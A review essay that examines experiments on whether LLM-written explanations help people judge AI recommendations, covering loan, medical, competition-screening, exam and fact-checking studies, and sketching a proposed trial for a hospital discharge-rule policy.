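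In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 turn SHAP values into short stories about why a model made a prediction. They surveyed 66 people without data-science training, who found the stories convincing in 93.2% of responses, and 36 data scientists, who did so in 77.8%. Only 38.9% of the data scientists felt the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7% expected the stories to do this for a general audience.

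Convincing stories can contain mistakes. One describes a rejected loan applicant as living in their own house, although the applicant rents, according to the data. In the survey's example about a student, readers also learned that the model's prediction of failure was correct. A teacher using such a model would have to decide whether to believe the prediction before knowing the result.

Another of their surveys suggests that people can find a story convincing even if the LLM that wrote it had no information about what caused the model's decision. In it, 82 people explained why an image classifier had made certain mistakes, such as labeling a lighthouse a missile, and then compared their explanations with an LLM's stories. When the LLM was told which part of the image had caused the mistake (a cloud, in the lighthouse example), 75.4% found its story at least as convincing as their own explanation.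 When the LLM had to guess, 66.8% did.

### Whether people understand the model better

Martens and colleagues also tested understanding with questions about a model that judges loan applicants. Each of 68 people answered four questions using stories and the same four using SHAP charts:

| Question | Correct with a story | Correct with a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best describes the model's reasons? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
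| How would changing two facts affect the model's decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the story or chart? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| What would you decide? (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The differences on the first two questions were statistically significant. The 50-point gap on the first question is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary. People with a story could look for the answer that resembled its summary, while people with a chart had to work out the summary themselves.

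The second question is a better test because people must use what they have learned to answer it. The gain of 16 points is substantial, but some of it could come from the choice of cases, since each question used a different applicant.

On the last question, the stories did not make people agree with the model more often. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that better understanding didn't simply make people defer to the model. But the question measures agreement, not whether the decision was right. With only 68 people, the true change in agreement could be as large as about 17 points in either direction.

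Martens and colleagues conclude that spending more time on the stories improved decisions. In their statistical model, an extra minute with a story was associated with a relative increase of only about 3.6% in correct answers. The estimate for charts was almost the same, though not statistically significant. Another possible explanation for the association is that careful people take longer and get more answers right.

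Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, tested understanding of an LLM judge, meaning an LLM that evaluates text, in this case by deciding whether a request is harmful. They first explain single decisions with a method called CLoVE:

1. An LLM suggests ideas that support or oppose the judge's decision.
2. LIME finds the words in the request that influenced the decision most.
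3. Another LLM removes ideas that those words don't support.

In the paper's example, the judge wrongly classes a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. CLoVE's explanation is that the request is harmful BECAUSE of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", DESPITE the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". A second method, GloVE, groups similar ideas from many such explanations, checks that each group's label fits its members and produces a set of general rules.

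Eighteen of the researchers' colleagues at IBM took part in the test. One group saw GloVE's rules and the other saw rules from an older method based on individual words. Each person then predicted the judge's decision on ten requests. Accuracy was 60% with GloVE and 58% with the older method, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were the same size, each gave 90 answers, and the difference was about two correct answers.

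People rated GloVE's rules as more useful than the other set of rules (p = 0.04). The researchers compared several ratings, so this one result is weak evidence. The study only compared the two sets with each other, so it can't show whether either was better than no explanation.

Gajcin and colleagues write that participants struggled to comprehend the rules. The rules' inaccuracy may have been another obstacle. On the collection of requests used for the test, the rules matched one judge's decisions 74% of the time and another's 60%, so even someone who applied them perfectly would have made many wrong predictions.

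### Whether people do better at a task

Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, measured what people achieved using learned rules. In their method, an AI agent attempts a task many times. An LLM compares the most and least successful attempts and writes a rule that describes the difference. The agent then continues learning, guided by the rule, and the cycle repeats.

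In a maze, for example, the agent learns by favouring the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + λ log π_L(a | s).

Here s is the agent's current situation, Q(s, a) is its estimated reward for action a, and π_L(a | s) is the probability an LLM gives that action after reading the rule. λ sets how strongly the rule counts. Suppose the rule is "go south on red" and the LLM gives south a probability of 0.90 and east 0.05. If λ is 0.25, the agent will favour south on a red square unless its estimated reward for east is at least 0.72 higher, so experience can override a bad rule.

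The researchers tested the rules with people in three studies:

| Task | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a way through a maze | 50 students | A rule from a similar maze, a picture of that maze's solution, or no help | Fewest steps with the rule |
| Rebuild an image from a description | 20 online workers | Descriptions that an LLM wrote with or without a learned rule | Faster and more accurate with the rule |
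| Describe a bird so that an image generator can recreate it | 12 online workers | With or without a learned rule | Better images when scored on species or colour, but no significant gain on background |

All the gains in the table were statistically significant, and the paper's charts show their size.

The maze study shows that text can help without describing the whole policy. Coloured squares hinted at the best direction. Red meant south, and blue meant north and then east. Every final rule included the red hint, but only 60% included the blue one. When an LLM tried to solve the maze with the final rules alone, it never reached the goal in time. The students presumably explored and used common sense where the rule gave no guidance.

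The rule may have helped more than the picture because it included only what carried over to the new maze, rather than because it was in words. The picture had an arrow in every square of the earlier maze, and most of those arrows were useless in the new one. A drawing of a red square with an arrow pointing south might have worked as well as the rule.

The other two studies also gave the rule an advantage. In the image-building task, the descriptions written without a rule were hard to follow and mixed different formats for positions. In the bird task, people who weren't given a rule such as "Describe the bird's coloration accurately" had to guess what mattered for the score, and one of them wrote that barbed wire is an uncomfortable place for a bird to stop.

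In the image-building task, the rule also looked much less successful when judged by participants' preferences than by performance. While 55% of participants preferred the descriptions written with the rule, about a third preferred the originals because they left more freedom. Srivastava and colleagues note that this freedom was irrelevant to rebuilding the image correctly.

The main gap for a ward manager is that these studies did not test whether people can spot a bad rule. Srivastava and colleagues swapped the labels on good and bad attempts, had an LLM write rules from them, and gave these misleading rules to their AI agents. The rules slowed the agents' learning in several tasks, but the human studies did not include a group given misleading rules. The researchers warn of "false trust in generated rules" where safety is at stake, and suggest that people check the rules first.

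### The missing trial

None of these studies gave people the same rule set with and without an LLM's prose and measured how often they made the right decision. Martens and colleagues compared text with a chart of the same kind of information, but measured agreement with the model. Srivastava and colleagues measured performance, but their comparison group did not see the learned rule in any form.

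A direct trial could use the hospital's policy. Everyone would see a patient's record, the recommended action and the printed rules, and would then choose a nurse, a telephone call or a letter. Researchers would assign people at random to four groups:

| Group | Additional text |
|---|---|
| Rules only | None |
| Template | A fixed sentence filled in with the patient's facts |
| LLM restatement | The same content in an LLM's words, with no added reasons |
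| LLM with reasons | The LLM's restatement plus medical reasons for the recommendation |

The template group would show whether ordinary wording helps. Researchers could compare it with the two LLM groups to separate the effect of fluent prose from that of added reasons. They would also have to check every restatement against the rules, or they could mistake the effect of a wording error for an effect of prose in general.

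For the trial, researchers need to know the right action for each patient, which they don't know in a real hospital. They could instead invent patients, set how likely each one is to stay at home after each action, and teach participants the facts behind those probabilities. For example, participants might learn that nurse visits help people of any age who have had many earlier admissions. They could then tell that the policy's action for the 64-year-old man, sending a letter, is wrong.

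Other wrong recommendations could come from faulty records. For example, the form might list no earlier admissions while a nurse's note mentions a stay last month. Every mistake needs a clue like this. Otherwise nobody could detect it, and the groups would do equally badly at catching mistakes even if prose made people less attentive.

The main measures would be discrimination and the share of patients who get the best action. A trust questionnaire would show whether people's confidence changes in the same direction as their decisions.

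Such a trial need not be enormous. Suppose prose cuts discrimination from 15 points to 5, as in the earlier example where people without it followed 75% of correct recommendations and 60% of wrong ones. Each person judges ten correct and ten wrong recommendations. People also differ from one another in discrimination, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The variance of one person's measured discrimination is then

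0.75 × 0.25 / 10 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 10 + 0.15² = 0.065

with rules only, and 0.044 by the same calculation with prose. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.065 + 0.044) / 0.10² ≈ 86 people.

Four groups would need 344 people. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many, about the number Leng and colleagues recruited for their restaurant experiment.

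If half the recommendations are wrong, participants may become more suspicious than staff who use a mostly reliable policy. A second version with fewer mistakes would show whether the effect of prose depends on the error rate, though it would need more cases to measure how people treat the wrong recommendations. Testing real ward managers would be harder still, because their knowledge of patients could help them catch mistakes but might also conflict with the invented facts.

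## Experiments in which a language model argues for a recommendation

In the largest experiments on LLM explanations, an AI system recommends an answer and an LLM writes reasons for it, but neither is based on a printed rule. Because the LLM justifies the recommendation instead of restating a rule, the results bear only indirectly on rule-set policies.

The results are still relevant, because an LLM that explains Rule 1 tends to add its own reasons, for example that a nurse can check a patient's medicines. These experiments also tested people, whereas Lukassen and colleagues used LLMs as judges. A good recommendation can improve decisions without an explanation, so the important comparison is between people who saw a recommendation with reasons and people who saw the same recommendation without them.

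### Screening proposals for a competition

MIT Solve runs annual competitions for projects with a social purpose, and screeners have to narrow down the entries before anyone studies them closely. For its 2024 challenge on health equity, a team led by Jacqueline Lane and Léonard Boussioux had 228 people (72 experts and 156 community screeners) screen 48 real proposals. Each person worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI, pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, and the same recommendations plus GPT-4's reasons.

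The team has since interpreted this experiment in three ways. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues first reported it in a 2024 working paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, which mainly measured what screeners did. Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal with either kind of AI help. When GPT-4 gave reasons, they followed it 12 percentage points more often on matters of opinion, but there was no significant difference when its objection was a matter of fact.

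The working paper warned that persuasive reasons could lead people to accept recommendations uncritically. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* was more positive, calling generative AI a possible "source of rigor" and the version with reasons "particularly effective". However, rejecting more proposals and agreeing more with GPT-4 does not necessarily mean making better decisions.

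The 2025 version, retitled *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), also reports on the quality of the 3,002 decisions. Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations, with or without reasons, made better decisions than screeners who had no AI help. Adding reasons made screeners follow GPT-4 more but did not improve their decisions.

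The newest and least favourable reading comes from the abstract of a talk by team member Charles Ayoubi at a November 2026 seminar of the research group TECHNIS. Judged against the opinions of independent experts, recommendations alone improved decisions, but reasons did not. Screeners who saw reasons were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, so they turned down more proposals that the experts would have kept. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the paper's explanation that reasons suppress "productive overrides", cases where a person rightly refuses bad advice.

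The experiment stayed the same, but the measure of success changed from agreement with GPT-4 to agreement with experts. According to the 2025 abstract, both kinds of AI help were better than no AI, but the 2026 abstract could mean that adding reasons cancelled the benefit altogether. Either way, screeners did at least as well without the reasons as with them. The experts' opinions are also an imperfect benchmark, because nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

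Wrong rejections are particularly harmful in this setting because nobody reviews a good proposal again once a screener rejects it, while a weak proposal that gets through can still fail at the next stage. A hospital would have the same problem if senior staff reviewed everyone on the list for a nurse but never reviewed the patients who got a letter.

### Neutral and persuasive arguments

Telling the LLM not to be persuasive might avoid this problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of tone on 320 people recruited online. GPT-4o received a short table of facts about a person and predicted either whether their income was above a threshold or, for students, whether they would pass a course. It was told to give the prediction first and then explain it, so it wrote the explanation to fit a prediction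 it had already made.

Participants saw the same table and the prediction. A quarter of them saw nothing else, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected persuasive text to lower it. People did differ in how often they followed the predictions (p = 0.03). The clearest increase came from the neutral explanations, so a hospital can't assume that a neutral tone makes a rationale harmless. The effect seemed to weaken with the extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

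In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately. With explanations, people followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. People were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw the prediction alone.

The explanations probably had no large effect on accuracy in either direction, but the experiment could have missed a small one. With 80 people per version and 20 decisions each, it could reliably detect only differences of about 5 percentage points or more. GPT-4o was right roughly 70% of the time, so if people had followed 5 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions, their accuracy would have risen by only 2 points.

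Persuasive explanations showed no advantage on other measures. People took longest to decide after reading the extremely persuasive ones. The share of participants who were more accurate than GPT-4o was about 30% when they saw only its prediction, 31% with neutral explanations, and 23% and 24% with the two persuasive versions. The differences between these percentages could be due to chance.

### Skin diagnosis by lay people and doctors

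A study of skin disease suggests that the effect of reasons depends on who reads them. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one experiment with 623 lay people and another with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the paper in August 2026.

The lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. An image-recognition model classified ten of the photographs correctly and two incorrectly. Some people saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, a set of similar images, or an explanation by GPT-4V, an LLM that can process pictures.

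Without AI, lay people were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | With LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| All 12 photographs | +4.8 | +7.7 |

The LLM's explanations produced both the largest gains and the largest losses of the four methods. The overall result was positive only because the AI was right in 10 of 12 cases, which gives an average of (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.7 points. Compared with the bare prediction, the explanation increased the gain by 4.8 points when the AI was right and the loss by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanation would do more harm than good once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

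Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's misleading explanations rarely described signs that weren't in the picture, but often applied vague criteria to features that were only partly present. In one case the model had wrongly classed a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the shape of one half did not match the other, which is a standard warning sign. Lay people had no way of knowing how much asymmetry matters. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

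The physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of many skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the LLM's explanation, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy.

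Xu and colleagues attribute the contrast to expertise. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while someone with less experience may treat it as part of the evidence.

That account is plausible, but the physicians' steady accuracy is weak evidence for it. Their accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could fall by at most 11.5 percentage points, while the lay people started near 70% and could lose much more. The physicians could also have followed bad advice without changing their score, by replacing one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI.

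Xu and colleagues also tested 320 medical students on the same task. They called a participant "deferential" if that person was right only on cases where the AI was right, and found more deferential participants among the students than among the physicians. But this measure depends on skill as well as deference, because a student who ignores the AI and doesn't recognize the disease also counts as deferential.

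The LLM's explanations did help the physicians judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. This can help a doctor decide when to ask a dermatologist.

The experiments also varied whether participants gave their own answer before or after seeing the AI's. Final accuracy was about the same either way. But seeing the AI's answer first increased the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 points on average, which was not statistically significant, and the share of deferential physicians with LLM explanations by 19 points. The 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of method and order, or about 19 per group, so the 19-point increase amounts to about four doctors.

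### Arguments for and against an answer

All the explanations so far argue for the recommendation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* also tested a two-sided version. The researchers showed high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could understand the problems but usually not solve them. The LLM DeepSeek R1 had answered the problems, and each person judged whether eight of its answers were correct. Half were wrong, and each correct judgment earned the participant 25 cents.

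There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either R1's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards by another LLM, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | False trust |
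|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

The paper's figures don't match its conclusion that the traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided version helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation. People told right answers from wrong ones better with every kind of text than with none, and they did as well with the full trace as with the two-sided arguments. Those two groups also tied for the highest accuracy, at 60.4%.

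The researchers say in a footnote that people who saw only the answer had the most false trust because they knew too little to judge it. But all five groups came from the same population. If the other groups had less false trust, the most likely reasons are chance or something useful in the text.

The paper's criticism is fairest for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%, but it raised acceptance of correct answers by much more. Since exactly half the answers were wrong, accepting more answers indiscriminately would not have improved accuracy. People shown the argument were 58.3% accurate, compared with 53.8% for those shown only the answer, so they were slightly better at judging the answers as well as more willing to accept them.

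These results are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The difference between accepting 54.2% and 46.9% of them is about seven judgments, which chance could easily produce. Chance could also explain the other groups' advantage over people who saw only the answer. The experiment gives a reason to test two-sided arguments further, but it hasn't shown that they work better than the alternatives.

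Participants' opinions of the texts were a poor indicator of how valuable the texts were. In 83% of cases, participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different LLM had written the argument afterwards. They said the same of the full trace, which R1 produced before giving its answer, in 56.5% of cases.

People accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful. They judged 56% of those answers correctly, compared with 67% of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful. Most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace was a useful warning. An LLM that turns muddled reasoning into clear prose may remove that warning.

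### Experiments in which reasons helped

The best result for LLM reasons comes from a set of studies that also includes one of the more discouraging ones. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first gave people Raven's matrices, which are grids of shapes with one panel missing. Twenty-seven people chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either an LLM's text or a heat map. They could change their minds at each step:

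| | Own answer | After AI's answer | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate without making them more confident, and the explanation did the reverse.

A second study with these puzzles had 100 people in five groups, and the AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. On the puzzles that the AI got wrong, people with LLM explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's estimated probability for each possible answer. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the explanations and probabilities came from different AI models, so the explanations may not have caused the difference.

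The third study used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with explanations and probabilities from ChatGPT-5. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten, and there were 20 people in each group:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
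| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LLM's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the LLM's explanations followed more of the AI's correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also the only group to score higher than the AI, which scored 60%. More blind agreement could not have produced this result, because people who accepted every answer would have scored exactly 60%.

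These results call for caution because the groups were small, and even the best one corrected no more than half of the AI's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for corrected errors, which suggests that one was copied by mistake. The gain in overall accuracy is the safer finding because further tests support it.

Like Lane's team, these researchers changed their interpretation. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and argued that fluent explanations systematically make people more confident and more reliant on AI. The August 2026 revision argues that the best kind of help depends on the task, which fits the LSAT result much better.

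Step-by-step reasoning from an LLM also helped physicians diagnose radiology cases in a 2026 study by Philipp Spitzer and colleagues. Physicians who saw the LLM's diagnosis and reasoning were 12.2% more accurate than those with no LLM support. Much of that gain could have come from the diagnosis itself, but they were still 7.2% more accurate than physicians who saw the diagnosis without reasons. The reasoning helped more than a list comparing several possible diagnoses, so a more balanced presentation doesn't always help more.

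In a small 2025 study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Shenghui Chen and colleagues asked people to judge whether plans for reaching a goal were correct. Explanations from the LLM made these judgments more accurate but had little effect on trust. Explanations had the opposite effect in the Raven's puzzles, raising confidence without changing accuracy.

The 240-person experiment on used-car prices by Mishra and colleagues gives weaker support for explanations. An AI system judged each car from its photograph and its technical specifications, then combined the two judgments into one piece of advice. Some participants also saw the judgment from each source, and some saw a written explanation. Explanations made people follow more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and their decisions became more accurate because most of the advice was right.

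In the same experiment, participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the photograph and the specifications supported the same conclusion. Agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. Seeing that the sources disagreed didn't change participants' decisions.

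### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones

Reasons may have helped in some experiments and not in others because the experiments differed in how often the AI was right, how much the readers knew, how easily they could check the reasoning, and how busy they were.

The AI's accuracy explains part of the pattern, namely the gains on used cars and the lay people's overall gain on skin photographs. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, had already found that earlier studies reporting a benefit from explanations usually involved an AI much more accurate than people. In each of those cases, letting the AI decide alone would have worked even better. In the paper's own experiments, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve on showing the AI's confidence.

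However, the AI's accuracy can't explain the LSAT result. The AI in that experiment was right only 60% of the time, yet its reasons raised people's accuracy by 24 points. GPT-4o's predictions about incomes and students were right more often, but its reasons brought no detectable gain.

Expertise also explains only some of the results. It fits the contrast between lay people and physicians in the dermatology study, subject to the reservations about how that study measured resistance. But physicians diagnosing skin conditions gained least from the LLM's reasons and those diagnosing radiology cases gained most, so a medical degree is evidently not enough to predict the effect. Lane and colleagues found in their first version that reasons influenced experts and non-experts alike. Their "experts", though, were employees, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve, and may have known more about the competition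 than about its health projects.

The ease of checking fits more of the results:

| Task | What readers could check | Accuracy with reasons, compared with a bare recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT questions | Each step, against the text of the question | 24 points higher |
| Plans | Each step, against the goal and the rules | Higher |
| Radiology cases | Each step, against the images and medical training | 7.2% higher |
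| Raven's matrices | Each step, by matching words to shapes | No gain |
| Incomes and students | The facts, but not what follows from them | No significant difference |
| Competition proposals | Facts about the project, but not matters of opinion | No gain |
| Skin photographs, lay people | Visible signs, but not what they mean | 2.9 points higher overall, but lower when the AI was wrong |
| Skin photographs, physicians | Visible signs, against medical training | 8.1 points lower, possibly by chance |

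An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find any step in the argument that doesn't follow. But someone told that a student will pass because she studies regularly and has few absences can confirm both facts in the table and still not know whether such students usually pass.

The best evidence on this point comes from comparisons within single experiments, where the people and the AI stay the same. In the first analysis of the competition, reasons had no extra influence on matters of fact, which screeners could look up, but a clear influence on matters of opinion, which they couldn't. That analysis measured agreement with GPT-4 rather than accuracy, but it suggests that people rely on an argument most when they can't check it.

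The exam problems offer a second comparison, because participants first said whether they knew how to solve each one. Here is how accurately they judged the AI's answers:

| Own knowledge of the problem | Answer only | With an argument for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 76.9% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 61.0% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 51.2% |

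The argument seemed to help people in the middle row most. People who already knew the answer didn't need it, and people who couldn't solve the problem may not have been able to evaluate it. The groups are small, so this is only tentative evidence, but it would explain why complete novices and people who already have an answer both gain little from reasons.

Explanations didn't help with Raven's matrices, even though these puzzles, like LSAT questions, contain all the information needed to check an answer. Perhaps checking took too much effort. Matching a paragraph about rotating triangles to a grid of shapes may be as hard as solving the puzzle. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier reading comprehension experiment in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task, and people just accepted the AI's answer. The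 researcher Helena Vasconcelos says people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. The results may also differ because the LSAT study used a newer LLM, whose explanations may have been better.

The physicians who looked at skin photographs are a second exception, since they had the training to check what the LLM wrote. But the 8.1-point difference may be noise in a group that size, and physicians who recognize only one condition in nine from a photograph may not have known enough to use the LLM's reasons.

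If ease of checking is what matters, an LLM's prose about a rule-set policy should help people notice wrong facts about a patient, but not rules that recommend the wrong action. Suppose an LLM writes that a patient qualifies for nurse visits because she is 70 and has three earlier admissions. A ward manager can check both facts in the record within seconds and might catch a clerical error. But if the LLM adds that nurse visits prevent readmissions in such patients, the manager can't check that on the ward. None of these experiments tested prose that restates a rule, so this is only a prediction.

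The effect of reasons may depend on workload, because a reader in a hurry may not check even what is easy to check. In a 2025 working paper, Lane and colleagues link the harmful effect of reasons to the mental load of the work. The screeners' mouse movements fit this idea. Those who clicked more when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when it gave reasons. But they may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation. The experiments described here didn't vary workload, so they can't separate the two possibilities. A simple way to do so would be to give half the screeners, chosen at random, twice as long for each proposal.

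## Ways of presenting a recommendation that help people judge it

Researchers have tested ways to reduce three of the problems described so far: evidence that readers can't check, prose that sounds equally sure whatever its support, and text that makes people follow good and bad advice alike. A design that makes people follow less wrong advice may just make them follow less advice of any kind, so it matters just as much whether they still follow correct advice.

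### Putting the evidence on the same screen

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. Half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty percentage, and could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation, either of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

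| | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Discrimination was between 37 and 39 points in every group, and the explanations didn't significantly change how often people used the verdicts. People who saw an explanation said they had used the documents in 71% of their decisions and the explanation in 61%. But the experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because everyone had access to them.

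Easy access to the evidence probably matters. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the evidence was on linked web pages, and participants clicked a link only 22% to 28% of the time.

Reading evidence also takes time. Participants had up to five minutes per claim, and sessions averaged about 30 minutes. In a pilot without a time limit, people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's output. A ward manager with a dozen patients to send home wouldn't have time to study the documents that way.

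Evidence for a rule is also harder to interpret than evidence for a claim about windmills. Twenty patient files would not show a manager what difference a nurse makes. If the hospital has the data, a small table comparing similar patients who got a nurse, a call or a letter would be more useful. Any figures should come with their source, because some participants found evidence with statistics more credible even though they didn't know where the statistics came from.

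### Stating how uncertain the advice is

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) tested whether showing people an AI's uncertainty helps them make decisions. The 445 participants predicted incomes, credit risks or students' results. Some decided alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with its estimated probability. Seeing the probability made people slightly more accurate than seeing the prediction alone (p = 0.049). It also brought their confidence closer to their accuracy and had no significant effect on how long they took.

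The researchers don't report reliance on correct and wrong predictions separately, so people may have become better at telling them apart or just more willing to follow an AI that was usually right. Seven of the 148 people who saw probabilities did better than the AI, compared with two of the 150 who saw only predictions. Nearly everyone would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction.

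In a second experiment with 600 people, a range of probabilities worked no better than a single figure, and the style of chart made no difference.

To check the quality of the probabilities, the researchers used the true answers, which a real user would not have. They ran the model on 100 slightly altered copies of each case and calculated the Brier score,

B = (1/n) × Σᵢ (y − pᵢ)²,

where y is the true outcome (1 or 0) and pᵢ is the predicted probability for copy i. Wrong predictions had high scores, but that is almost automatic. If the probabilities are on the correct side of 50%, the score has to be below 0.25. The check therefore says little about whether outcomes with a stated probability of 80% happened 80% of the time.

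People also respond to certainty figures that are unrelated to accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, yet participants used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. A hospital that displays a probability therefore needs to know that the figure is accurate. This is harder to establish for a recommendation than for a forecast, because the hospital never observes what would have happened under the alternative.

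Verbal hedges add only a few words. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment in which first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but...", reduced people's reliance on an LLM's answers. Readers may also respond to other cues, since *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied 30% more on language models they perceived as more competent. A hedge such as "a nurse may help" also doesn't give the reason for the uncertainty, which for Rule 1 is that only 20 patients support it.

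### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes to advice written by GPT-4o. They recruited 400 people, who each answered two LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and answered again. The advice came in four versions:

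- The ordinary version gave an answer and an explanation.
- The second added a disclaimer asking readers to verify the information and adapt it to their problem.
- The third highlighted words to which the LLM had given a low probability. Red marked words below about 37%, and pink those below about 61%.
- The fourth argued for an answer without stating it, so that readers had to work it out.

The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, "followed" means the person moved more than halfway towards the suggested number.

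| | LSAT: followed good advice | LSAT: followed bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice | Time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% | – |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% | About the same |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% | Longer |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% | Longest, nearly double for the jars |

The disclaimer did best on the LSAT questions, where it increased discrimination from 10 points to 27. This gain is somewhat suspect, because the disclaimer was the same for good and bad advice and people spent hardly any extra time reading. It was also one of many comparisons and only just reached significance (p = 0.04), and there was no significant gain for the jars. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions in either task. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore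 a disclaimer they see every day.

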